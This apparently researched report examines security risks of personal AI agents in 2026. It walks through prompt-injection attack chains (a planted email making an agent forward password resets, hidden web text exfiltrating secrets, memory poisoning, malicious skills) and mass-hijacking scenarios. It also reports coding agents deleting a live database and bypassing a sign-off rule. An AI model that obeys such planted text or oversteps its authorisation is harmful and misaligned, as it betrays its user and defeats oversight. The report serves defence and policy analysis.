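# Security and governance risks of personal AI agents

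## What personal AI agents do and what people hand over to them

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts on behalf of one person, using that person's accounts, data or money. It can read the person's mail, book a trip, fill in a form or dispute a bill. At the start of 2026, such agents were mostly a hobby for programmers. By December, Meta and OpenAI were offering them to the general public, and several other companies had their own products.

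Personal AI agents matter for security and public administration because the user, the individual for whom the agent acts, hands over both a task and the authority to make the decisions it requires. An outsider who gains control of the agent gains that authority too. The provider, the company or project that supplies and usually runs the agent, can tilt its decisions. Banks, shops and public offices receive requests without knowing who really wrote them. Anyone the agent deals with during a task, including another agent, is a counterparty.

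A chatbot only produces answers. If someone asks one why their internet bill went up, it can explain the charges and draft a complaint, and the person then decides whether to send it, whereas an agent can send the complaint itself. Meta used this contrast to launch its agent Muse, which it said "doesn't just answer questions" (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). In practice the distinction is not sharp. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a system that perceives its environment, reasons with some autonomy and acts towards goals the user sets. They look at how much work a system completes between moments of human involvement, rather than sorting systems into agents and non-agents.

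A personal agent usually uses its user's identity, credentials and system access, while an agent that a firm or government runs for itself can have its own. Companies can set these up separately for each of the specialist workplace agents in OpenAI's Dots line, The Indian Express reported. An IT department can then look up what the company's agent did and close its account. When a personal agent places an order with a shop, the order appears to come from the user.

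### An overcharge on an internet bill

Suppose a user's internet bill rises from $60 to $75 a month (the figures are invented). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists catching "an unexpected increase in your internet bill" among the things a Dot will do, so the agent may well notice before the user does. In that case, the agent has already decided that $15 a month is worth disputing. If the user gives the order, it will probably be short, such as "sort out my internet bill", and the agent has to decide whether that means getting a refund, restoring the old price, or finding a cheaper company.

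The language model at the core of the agent then breaks the goal into steps: find the recent bills and the contract, compare them, contact the company, and look up rival offers in case it refuses. The agent decides the order of the steps and how to contact the company. Checking rival offers first gives the user a stronger bargaining position, but complaining first is quicker. Users used to make this choice themselves, mostly without noticing it.

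The agent then searches the mailbox, opens the bills and signs in to the company's customer page. It decides which documents are relevant and when to stop looking. If $60 was a promotional price that ran out after twelve months, there is no overcharge, but the line that shows this may be on page four of a PDF. Reading also gives outsiders a way to manipulate the agent, since anyone can send an email and the agent may mistake text inside it for an instruction (prompt injection).

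Once it has the facts, the agent fills in the dispute form or opens a chat with the company's support desk, which may itself be an AI agent. It decides how hard to push and what to disclose, such as whether the user would really leave. If the company offers $10 off in return for a new 24-month contract, a well-configured agent asks the user before accepting, because the contract would bind them.

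Finally, the agent reports back. "Your bill is down by $10 a month" is true, but a user who reads only that will not learn about the 24 months, or that the agent dropped the $45 from the last three bills from its claim. Choosing what goes into the report is the oddest decision to hand over, because the user needs the report to check all the others.

### Permissions, memory and approval prompts

How much of this the agent may do alone depends on its permissions, the technical settings that allow it to read or change something, such as a mailbox or a payment card. Users grant many of them by connecting apps, which lets the agent reach an existing account through a software interface. Muse connects to Gmail, Apple's and Google's calendars, and the restaurant-booking service OpenTable, according to The Business Times' *Meta's new Muse AI app tops charts, draws strong reviews*. For email, the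 user chooses whether Muse may only read or also send. Without such a connection, the agent can open the website in a browser and sign in with a saved password. Meta and OpenAI both say that the agent can use the password without seeing it. This should keep a manipulated agent from revealing the password, but it does not limit what the agent does once it is inside the account.

ChatGPT's settings run from strict to loose. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four:

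- "Always ask" requires the user's consent before the system reads app information or changes anything.
- "Allow read actions" lets it read freely but not make changes without asking.
- "Allow low-risk actions" lets it carry out whatever OpenAI's checks class as low-risk.
- "Allow all actions" removes the additional prompts for supported actions. OpenAI leaves this option out of the standard account-wide menu, but it may appear for an individual app.

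If the settings do not already cover an action, the agent can show an approval prompt, which describes the action and asks the user to allow or refuse it. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need extra review include sending a message, deleting a file, buying something and sharing health or financial data. The user can allow the action once. Some prompts also offer a button that allows all later low-risk actions in the same account, or every supported action, so a hurried choice can stay in effect for months. Tightening the permission later does not disconnect the account, which the user has to do separately.

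OpenAI has been reducing how often it asks users for permission. According to its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), on 14 September it began applying each user's general permission setting to new health data connections. That setting is "Allow low-risk actions" unless the user has changed it. OpenAI said it made the change because more than 70% of the health feature's users had already chosen to let ChatGPT use the data without asking each time. In December it advertised that Dots had become less likely to ask again for permission the user had already given. Controls on payments remain stricter. Before a Dot pays through ChatGPT Wallet, the user sees the merchant, items, total and card, and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan.

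The agent also stores what it learns. Muse can pick up a detail that a user mentioned once, such as a friend's dietary restrictions, and users can tell it to forget specific things. Dots users cannot delete a single memory and have to delete the whole Dot to clear what it has picked up (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*). Memory is a large part of what makes an agent useful, because users don't have to repeat information such as their budget. It also puts in one place a picture of the user that no single mailbox or bank account contains. Meta says that it keeps Muse conversations away from its advertising systems and that users can opt out of having their interactions train its models.

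Personal AI agents do much of their work while the user is away. Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, in effect a remote computer with its own browser, and keeps working after the user closes the app. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes it as more proactive and longer-running than typical chatbots. When a Dot has no task, it does "proactive research" through the connected apps. OpenAI restricts it to reading during this research, so it cannot send messages, change content or control the browser. Both companies let users look up what the agent has been doing, but this only helps users who check.

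### The products in use at the end of 2026

OpenClaw began as a weekend project by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. Willison (2026) dates the first entry in its code history to 25 November 2025. It is free, open-source software that runs continuously in the background and uses whichever language model the user picks. With a hosted model such as Claude or GPT, whatever the agent passes to the model goes to that model's provider. Neurohive describes OpenClaw as sending no data to external servers, but this can be true only if the model also runs on the user's own machine.

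Interest in OpenClaw is easier to measure than its use. By the end of January, Steinberger claimed in *Introducing OpenClaw* that the project had more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, where a star is more like a bookmark than an installation. Later counts were 145,000 in early February (Fortune, 2026), 196,000 on 15 February (Willison) and 247,000 on 2 March (Neurohive). TechCentral.ie's *OpenClaw creator announces move to OpenAI* (2026) gives an estimate of 2.3 million downloads in a single month, but this doesn't show how many people kept the program running. By then Steinberger had announced that he would join OpenAI and that the project would move to a foundation.

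Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, free for basic use, with subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Most of the public numbers come from Sensor Tower, a market-intelligence firm that estimates app use from samples and statistical models. It estimated 902,000 downloads in the first six days. By 20 October the total was 10.9 million, 10.2 million of them in the United States, according to Exame's *Muse, IA da Meta, supera 10 milhões de downloads nos EUA* (2026). Sensor Tower put daily users at 2.5 million on 16 October. Infobae's *Muse, app de IA de Meta, superó los 10 millones de descargas* (2026) gives the firm's retention estimates: 30% of Muse's US users were still using it after seven days and 23% after fourteen, compared with 19% and 16% for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok combined. Heavy advertising helped, and Sensor Tower estimates that Meta spent 39% of its October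 advertising budget on Muse.

A few weeks after Muse launched, more than 3 million people were giving it at least one prompt a week, according to internal Meta data reported in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. Cadena 3's *Muse de Meta supera los 10 millones de usuarios* reported that on Meta's third-quarter earnings call, Mark Zuckerberg spoke of more than 10 million users and said about a quarter of those who had set Muse up used it daily. The 10 million figure is very close to the number of downloads, and many people download an app and then forget it. The roughly 2.5 million daily users are a better measure of regular use, though download counts miss people who use Muse inside WhatsApp. Some users also make purchases through Muse, and Zuckerberg said more than a quarter of the active users who do so spend over $200 per purchase on average.

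OpenAI introduced Dots on 29 September to subscribers of its Pro plans, which start at $100 a month, and of one business plan. On 2 December it extended them to the $20 Plus plan worldwide and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, which the Pro launch had left out. A Dot could connect to over 4,000 services at launch and more than 10,000 plug-ins and services in December, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). OpenAI says ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, which indicates how far Dots could spread but not how many people have one. Dots compete with Google's Gemini Spark, Microsoft's Autopilot and SpaceXAI's Grok Bot.

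### Four ways an agent can fail its user

An agent makes a mistake when it tries to do what the user wanted but gets it wrong, for instance by disputing a charge that the contract allows. It overreaches when it goes beyond what the user authorised without an attacker's involvement, for instance by signing a 24-month contract without asking. A hijacked agent uses its user's permissions to carry out an outsider's instructions, as when a planted email about a bill gets it to send the user's bank statements to a stranger. A disloyal agent may do competent work within its limits but still serve someone else, for instance by recommending the internet company that pays the agent's provider a commission. A more capable model should make fewer mistakes, and tighter permissions limit overreach and hijacking, but neither prevents disloyalty.

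OpenAI's Dots made a few mistakes in live demonstrations at their launch, where the presenter could see the problem and move on. A more serious case in 2025 involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to Wang and colleagues, Kiro was working on a bug with the high-level access of one of the engineers. Two people normally have to sign off any change to a live system, but Kiro got around this rule and knocked out a cloud service in mainland China for about thirteen hours. The outage was a mistake, and Kiro also overreached by bypassing the sign-off, which might have caught that mistake.

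The clearest case of overreach in the same paper dates from July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's live database. Its report afterwards read: "I deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze". The founder found out once the deletion was complete. Replit's agent and Kiro are programming tools rather than full personal agents, but the same problems with access and authorisation could arise with a personal agent, which has access to a mailbox and a payment card.

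Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents into twelve kinds of failure and found all twelve at both low and high autonomy. The failures took different forms at high autonomy, including harm to people who had never used the agent and actions that nobody could undo. They conclude that what a person can see, stop and reverse depends on how the agent is set up as well as on the model. Their cases come from two public repositories that rely on media reports, so the collection is good evidence for the kinds of failure but poor evidence for their frequency.

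On 28 September 2026, the day before Dots appeared, an OpenAI safety executive said the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had fallen slightly short of its standard for "staying within scope and authorization". CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who put it more mildly, saying the model was "a little bit worse on a few of the evals". Dots launched on the older GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI put a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, into preview for its work and coding products on 17 November. Evidently OpenAI did not think permission settings and approval prompts were enough to make up for a model that strayed outside its instructions.

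### From private delegation to a public matter

A bad agent, like a careless accountant, is primarily a problem for its user. It also becomes a problem for other people, partly because so many people use it. With 2.5 million daily users, an error that affects one user in a thousand on a given day affects 2,500 people. A capable agent also has effects at this scale. If it gets good at disputing internet bills, internet companies will hear from many customers who would not otherwise have complained.

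Those users also depend on few providers. Everyone who uses Muse relies on Meta's software and cloud, so a flaw in either can affect all of them at once, whereas human assistants make different errors on different days. Having only a handful of companies to deal with makes regulators' work easier, but it also means attackers have fewer companies to study.

The other party often cannot tell that it is dealing with an agent. Muse can sign in with logins its user already has. ChatGPT Wallet hides the real card number from the shop as well as from the agent. OpenAI plans to give each Dot its own email address, which would make some of its messages recognisable as an agent's, but a login with the user's password would still look like the user. The internet company that receives the complaint about the $75 bill may have no way of knowing whether it came from the customer, an agent following its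 instructions, an agent exceeding them, or an agent working for a thief.

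## How outsiders take control of a personal agent

Prompt injection is the best-studied way to hijack an agent. The attacker puts instructions for the agent in text it will read, such as an email, and does not need the user's password or access to the provider's servers.

### Why a model obeys text that it only reads

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what comes next. The provider's standing instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email all go into that sequence. The provider can put markers around the email and train the model to treat marked text as information rather than instructions. The model usually does so, but no separate mechanism enforces this learned behavior.

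*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with a much older flaw. SQL is the language in which programs query databases, and for years attackers could type a command into a web form and get the database to run it. Programmers can now prevent this by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. This separation isn't available in a language model, which receives instructions and data as a single sequence. In David C's example, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV instructing the system to approve it.

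Agents often have to follow instructions in what they read, so training a model to ignore all of them would not work. For example, a dentist may email patients asking them to confirm an appointment by replying, and a refund form may list which boxes to fill in. The agent has to work out which instructions its user would want it to follow, and an attacker tries to write one that looks legitimate.

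### From a planted email to a stolen account

Obeying a stranger's text does little harm if the agent can't do much. Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send things out. Connecting a mailbox may give an agent all three, since a mailbox holds private data, accepts messages from anyone and can send them. The ability to send is also hard to remove, because an agent can pass information to whoever runs a web address just by loading an image from it.

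In one of Willison's examples, an attacker emails the user a note addressed to their assistant, asking it to forward password-reset messages to another address and then delete them. If the agent reads the note while going through the mailbox and mistakes the request for the user's own, the attacker can visit an online shop where the user has an account and click "forgot password". The agent forwards the shop's reset link to the attacker and deletes the email. The attacker can then set a new password and order goods with the stored card. The agent uses only permissions that the user granted, and the reset looks ordinary to the shop.

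Researchers have demonstrated similar chains on real products. *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes an attack by the security firm PromptArmor on Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool. PromptArmor hid instructions in one-pixel text on a web page that posed as a technical guide. The tool read the page, collected passwords and code from the user's workspace, and sent them out by opening a malicious site in its browser. In another case, a connector for GitHub could read public comments, open private projects and publish changes, so a single tool had all three parts of the trifecta. Willison lists more than a dozen products with such vulnerabilities between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route used to send the data out.

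The trifecta describes data theft, but an agent can also do damage without sending data out. If the agent has permission to delete files or pay bills, an attacker only needs to plant text that it will read.

### Malicious add-ons and corrupted memory

An add-on gives an agent a new ability, such as reading a calendar or checking prices. It may contain both code and written instructions, and the user installs it on purpose, so a malicious one doesn't have to get past the model. OpenClaw's add-ons are called skills. In May 2026, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency told OpenClaw users to install only trusted skills, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore warns of cybersecurity risks from autonomous AI agents*. The Online Citizen's *Singapore warns against unrestricted use of OpenClaw AI agents on sensitive systems* (2026) reports that another Singaporean agency warned that month that badly configured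 OpenClaw systems could end up "running amok".

Add-ons that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. If one reads private files and another fetches web pages, a user who installs both gives the agent all three parts of the trifecta, without a warning from either developer. Willison criticizes the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models, for encouraging people to mix tools from different sources in this way.

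AI browsers combine these abilities from the start. A researcher told Fortune (2025) that an ordinary browser treats web pages as untrusted, but an agentic browser lets their content influence what it does, often while the user is signed in to other sites. After OpenAI released its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, its own testers found a new class of prompt injections that worked on it. The company responded by retraining the model and strengthening safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

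The Cyber Security Agency also warned about memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets the agent to store something false or harmful. For example, an email might mention in passing that the user's landlord has a new bank account. The agent saves this as a fact, and when the user asks it to pay the rent three weeks later, it uses the wrong account. By then the email may be gone, and nothing in the rent request looks suspicious. Success rates for prompt injection usually come from single tasks, so they are a poor guide to this kind of delayed attack. Removing one false memory from a Dot also means deleting the whole Dot.

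### How often attacks succeed

Much of the best public evidence comes from Gray Swan, a security company that invites people to attack AI models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on its large public competition for indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's text reaches the agent through emails, documents or code. Their co-authors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI. Gray Swan and its partners then built a benchmark with 28 new scenarios, including data theft and unwanted payments. They kept 1,130 attacks from participants that worked across several models.

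Anthropic used this benchmark in the July 2026 system card, or safety report, for its Claude Opus 5 model. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of at least one success. The 15-attempt figure was 5.5% for the older Claude Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. These results call for some caution because Anthropic ran the comparison itself and its own model did best. However, it tested Claude without extra filters, while the rivals may have had some.

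Anthropic acknowledges that a model that resists a fixed set of attacks can still be vulnerable to new ones, so it also ran tests in which the attackers learned from earlier attempts. The table shows the share of all attempts that succeeded with the models' extended reasoning switched on.

| Setting | Test | Opus 4.8, no filters | Opus 5, no filters | Opus 5, with filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 7.03% | 0.56% | 0.18% |
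| Operating a computer screen | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 7.14% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Browsing the web | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0% |

The browsing row matters most for personal agents. Professional attackers wrote the injections, and Anthropic chose web environments in which the model was certain to see them. No attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, which is a strong result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the true share of vulnerable ones could be as high as about 2%.

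OpenAI says in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra, the model on which Dots launched, is "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers are difficult to compare because Anthropic's practice of reporting each setting separately is unusual, as VentureBeat noted of the Opus 4.8 card.

Injections on live websites are rarer and cruder than those in the tests. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrasings typical of injections. After checking the matches, it confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight in a million. Site operators had placed about 80% of these injections, often to annoy or detect AI crawlers, and the most common template is a request for random numbers. Including those found through two other search services, roughly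 1,500 injections were attempts to manipulate reputations.

They also tested 100 of these injections by presenting each page in four formats to 13 models and asking for a summary. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models given plain text did so 8% of the time, and commercial closed models 0.6% overall. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but followed it anyway. Summarising a page is much simpler than running someone's errands, so these figures measure how readily the models follow injected instructions, not the risk to a complete agent.

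Google ran a similar search on several monthly snapshots of the same archive, each with two to three billion pages. It filtered for known phrasings, had its Gemini model classify the results, and checked them by hand. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the number of injections, so the rise may be from a very low base, and it gave no success rate. It found few attempts at data theft and no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published. It expects more and better attacks, because agents have become more valuable targets and attackers can automate their work. Neither study covers private mailboxes, and Common Crawl includes little social media, though personal agents do much of their reading in these places.

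### What repetition does to a low rate

If each hostile encounter independently succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *n* encounters is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Over 100 encounters, this is about 63% with a 1% success rate and about 18% with a 0.2% success rate.

Repeated attacks on an agent are not independent, because some situations are much easier to attack than others and further attempts in a resistant one add little. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a 2025 Gray Swan test succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. Independent attempts would have succeeded 38% of the time within ten and 99% within a hundred. In Opus 5's screen-operation test, all 15 successes in 2,800 attempts (0.54%) came from one of the 14 scenarios.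 The formula assumes independence, so it overstates the danger from an attacker who keeps trying the same thing, though the danger can still be large. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer screen succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

The number of encounters is harder to estimate than the success rate. At a rate of eight injected pages per million, an agent that browsed at random would have to open about 12 million pages to meet a hundred injections. With email, however, the attacker decides how many messages to send, and each costs almost nothing. If someone emailed all the users of an agent as popular as Muse, which has 2.5 million daily users, and the attack worked on 0.2% of them, one mailing would hijack 5,000 agents. Filters would reduce the number, and a provider might notice the campaign within hours, but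 an attacker with that many targets doesn't need a high success rate.

### Defences and their costs

Training models to resist attacks has produced large gains and requires nothing from the user, but a gain in one setting may not carry over to another. Attempts to take control of Anthropic's Mythos 5 succeeded 0.45% of the time when it was writing code and 29.7% of the time when it was browsing without filters. The provider has to repeat its tests for each model and each kind of work, and users have to rely on the results it publishes.

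Filters are separate programs that check what the model reads and does. Anthropic uses one type to look for injected instructions in incoming material and another to block dangerous actions. With both on, the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 in the browser fell from 31.5% to 0.08%. In the screen-operation test, where only the incoming filter was on, it fell from 7.14% to 5.11%. Filters can block legitimate work, and Anthropic's attack tables don't show how often this happens. Willison distrusts products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. David C is particularly wary of filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can reword the attack.

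A more fundamental approach is to keep untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. David C points to CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich. For the internet bill, one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan to find the last four bills, extract the amounts, and draft a complaint if they have risen. A second model reads the bills but has no tools, and returns only the values the plan calls for. Ordinary software runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and applies fixed rules, such as never sending bank details to an address found in an email. An instruction planted in a bill can then falsify an amount but cannot add a step to the plan.

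An agent built like CaMeL is less flexible than an ordinary one. If page four of the contract shows that $60 was only a promotional price, an ordinary agent can drop the complaint and look for a cheaper company, but a CaMeL-style agent can do this only if its plan allowed for it. A request such as "do what my landlord's email asks" is even harder to handle, because the untrusted text is supposed to determine the action. Someone also has to write the rules about where data may go. Willison notes that such designs are for developers and do little for users who assemble their own set of tools.

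Narrow permissions limit the damage when other defenses fail. David C likes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent that had just opened a stranger's email could do only what a stranger may do. The rule would stop the password-reset theft, but it would also stop the agent from opening the customer account after reading an email from the internet company. The Record reports that the rule's author accepted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". OpenAI's milder advice, according to Fortune, is to give an agent specific instructions instead of broad access.

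If an agent must get approval before important actions, the user has a chance to stop an attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends making approval mandatory for payments, data exports, the use of credentials and destructive actions. Each approval request takes time, and the agent has to wait if the user is asleep. Approval also works only if the user can recognise the attack. A request to forward a document to "your accountant" looks normal unless the user checks the address, and people who see many requests may stop reading them. The agent can also leak data through a web address it opens, which may not trigger an approval request.

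### Whether anyone can remove the flaw

David C wrote in December 2025 that there is a good chance prompt injection will never be fixed the way SQL injection was. He calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises against using them where the remaining risk is too high. OpenAI conceded the same month that the problem may never be fully solved. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a zero success rate for attacks, but only in Anthropic's own software.

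These positions are compatible. David C is talking about a guarantee, which programmers have for a correctly written database query but nobody has for a language model. Anthropic's figures measure how often attacks succeed under given conditions, and that rate has fallen quickly. The figures don't establish whether the rate is low enough for an agent with access to a bank account, where one successful attack can be expensive.

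The test figures could be too pessimistic. Attackers in these tests know the scenarios and can try up to 200 times, while a criminal usually doesn't know how the target has set up the agent and risks detection with each failure. The figures could also be too optimistic, because developers choose the scenarios and, as the Atlas case shows, whole classes of attack can turn up after release. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic and may not apply to Muse and Dots, which come from other companies. For now, it makes sense to set an agent's permissions on the assumption that some attack will eventually succeed.

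### What Singapore tells users to do

On 6 November 2026, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, Government Technology Agency and Infocomm Media Development Authority published advice for consumers on personal AI agents. They warn that scammers may now target the agent instead of the person. CNA's *Singapore authorities warn of privacy, security risks from personal AI agents* lists Dots, Muse, Grok Bot, Hermes and OpenClaw among its examples of these agents. The agencies say that "the best protection is to limit what your agent can see or do" (Lee, 2026, *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy*).

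Users should connect only the accounts that a task requires and keep agents away from banking, government and healthcare services. They should not give agents card details, passwords or one-time codes. Many services send codes by email, where an agent with access to the mailbox can read them, so the authorities suggest using a separate email account for codes. They also recommend starting with read-only access and approving important actions one at a time. Users should set limits in the app's settings, because an agent may not consistently follow limits that are only typed into the chat.

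Users should also watch the agent while it browses and keep it signed out of important accounts. If something goes wrong, they should stop the agent, disconnect the affected accounts, change their passwords, and check for new payees or forwarding rules. Lee adds that they should save activity records before deleting suspicious memories or add-ons. Users may be liable for what their agents do.

An agent can still do most of the tedious work in the internet bill task under this advice. With read-only access to a mailbox, it can notice the extra $15, find the contract, compare rival offers and draft a complaint. The user then has to sign in to the customer page and approve the message, which takes a few minutes. The advice limits shopping more. Lynette Owens, a consumer education expert, told CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that she would let an agent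 compare deals but would not give it her credit card. Anyone who follows that rule can't use the purchasing features that Meta and OpenAI have built into their products.

The advice to watch the agent is the hardest to follow given how people use these products, since Muse and Dots are meant to work while the user does something else. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, told CBS News that he doesn't trust any commercial agent with his email. Chris Franco, who runs a marketing firm, lets several agents search his Gmail account. He asked them to put his receipts into a spreadsheet, a job he thinks would have taken him hours, and within ten minutes they had found a few subscriptions he wasn't using. That job requires only read access to one mailbox, but if his password resets arrive there, the agents can read those too.

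## From hijacked agents to national security

A business owner who lets an agent search his mailbox for receipts mainly puts himself at risk. The risk extends to the state if the user is a defence official, if an attacker gets into thousands of mailboxes at once, or if the company behind the agent has to obey a hostile government.

### Spying through an official's private agent

Suppose a procurement officer at a defence ministry uses a personal agent at home. The agent can read her private email, family calendar, contacts and phone location. None of these contains a classified document. But her calendar shows that she will be away for two weeks in May, a hotel confirmation names a small port, and three colleagues have written to her about the same flight. Anyone who reads all of this can guess that she and three colleagues are about to inspect something at the port for the ministry.

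A foreign intelligence service first needs her private email address, which it might find in a school newsletter or a leaked customer list. It then sends her an ordinary-looking invitation containing hidden instructions, which the agent reads while sorting her email. Most such attempts fail against the best current models. If this one works, the agent looks up her trips and contacts and sends them out. The instructions can also poison the agent's memory, so that it copies later travel bookings to an "expenses" address that belongs to the spies. In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, point out that such a compromise can last as long as the agent's memory does.

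The officer's husband may be an easier target. His agent reads the same family calendar, and the ministry has not trained him to be careful. A contractor's agent may be more valuable, because a small contractor may keep drawings and delivery dates in ordinary email.

There appears to be no public case of a state spying on someone through that person's own agent. The risk is inferred from demonstrations on real products, such as PromptArmor's attack on Antigravity. Hayum and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which an adversary plants a malicious file on a server and an agent working there hands over classified information.

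In the publicly known espionage cases, the attackers used agents, and the attacks as reported did not require the victims to have agents of their own. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that hackers had used agents built on Claude against more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It linked the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* reports that the hackers emptied email accounts at two or more makers of drone components and hijacked WhatsApp accounts to copy conversations, targeting at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. They also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and tried to infect guests' phones and laptops.

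### What an agent adds to a phone and a mailbox

A sceptic can use the same cases to argue that personal agents change little. An official's phone already records where she goes and whom she calls, her cloud mailbox holds years of correspondence, and spies have ways of getting both. In another campaign, Chinese hackers posed as experts such as Lynne Parker, a former White House official, and emailed people who work on AI policy. The Straits Times' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal e-mails from AI experts* reports that the messages proposed a collaboration and then directed targets to a site that stole passwords. A spy who gets an email password this way can read the whole mailbox, whether or not an agent is connected to it.

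The sceptic is largely right about stored data, but agents change how an attacker gets at it. The AI policy campaign needed the target to click and enter a password. One recipient, Alex Engler, thought the message "felt slightly, nebulously off" and checked with others in his field. An attack on an agent needs no click, and the user may never see the message. The agent may well be harder to fool than a tired official, but if it is fooled, there is no human recipient to become suspicious as Engler did.

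An agent also connects accounts that used to be separate. A hijacked agent may have access to a Google mailbox, an Apple calendar and a restaurant-booking account, as well as its own notes on the user's habits, whereas the mailbox password wouldn't open the other two accounts. The agent can also accept a meeting in the officer's name or ask a colleague to resend an attachment. A thief with her password can do this too, but mail services often flag a login from an unfamiliar device, whereas the agent's access is already authorized.

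Spies gain less than it seems from a hijacked agent's ability to search the victim's files and pick out what is interesting, which once took analysts weeks. They can sort stolen files with their own agents, as the hackers in the Ukrainian case did with hundreds of gigabytes of data.

### One flaw in many agents

Personal agents of the same make share a model, default settings and updates, and many share popular add-ons. Attackers who find wording that gets past the model's defenses can reuse it on every agent that uses the model. They can also publish a malicious add-on and wait for people to install it, or buy a trusted one and make it malicious. An attacker who breaks into a developer's update system could reach every user within hours.

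Most of the evidence comes from OpenClaw. Many copies accepted connections from any internet address without requiring a login, and some stored passwords to other services as plain text, according to a Chinese alert described in Cui's *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (2026). Wang Liejun of the Chinese security firm QAX told Asia Times that hackers can scan for such installations and take them over. China's vulnerability database recorded 111 flaws associated with OpenClaw in two weeks of April 2026. Another Chinese agency found many counterfeit skills containing Trojans, programs that let an attacker in, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*. CNCERT, China's cyber emergency team, warned that malicious add-ons could turn users' devices into "botnet nodes", machines that an attacker commands as a group (Global Times'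 *CNCERT issues risk alert on OpenClaw as AI agent goes viral* (2026)).

There is documented evidence of malicious add-ons and exposed installations, but no documented count of victims. The figure of 111 flaws does not show how many attacks occurred. No public case seems to show an attacker using a single flaw to take control of personal agents on a national scale.

Agents could also infect each other. Hayum and colleagues cite "Agent Smith", an experiment in which Gu and co-authors put an attack into the memory of one agent in a simulated network of a million. The agents met in random pairs, and after 27 to 31 rounds the attack had reached all of them. This is close to the minimum of 20 rounds, which it would have taken if the number of infected agents had doubled every round. However, the simulated agents were much more alike than real ones, and personal agents still deal mostly with people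 and websites.

### What 10,000 hijacked agents could do

Suppose an agent has 10 million users, about as many as had downloaded Muse by mid-October. An attacker sends all of them a planted email, and it works on 0.1% of their agents, half the single-attempt rate that Anthropic measured for Opus 5. The attacker would then control 10,000 agents.

The attacker could have all 10,000 hijacked agents search their users' mail for words such as "ministry" or "clearance". If we assume for illustration that one user in 200 works for the government or the armed forces, about 50 of the agents would belong to such people. The attacker could also use the users' genuine accounts to write to people who trust them. If each user has 100 contacts, a false report of a bank failure would reach up to a million people, and the same message could carry an injection aimed at the recipients' agents. If each agent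 may spend $50 without asking, the attacker could take up to $500,000. The agents could also file claims and complaints with public offices in real people's names.

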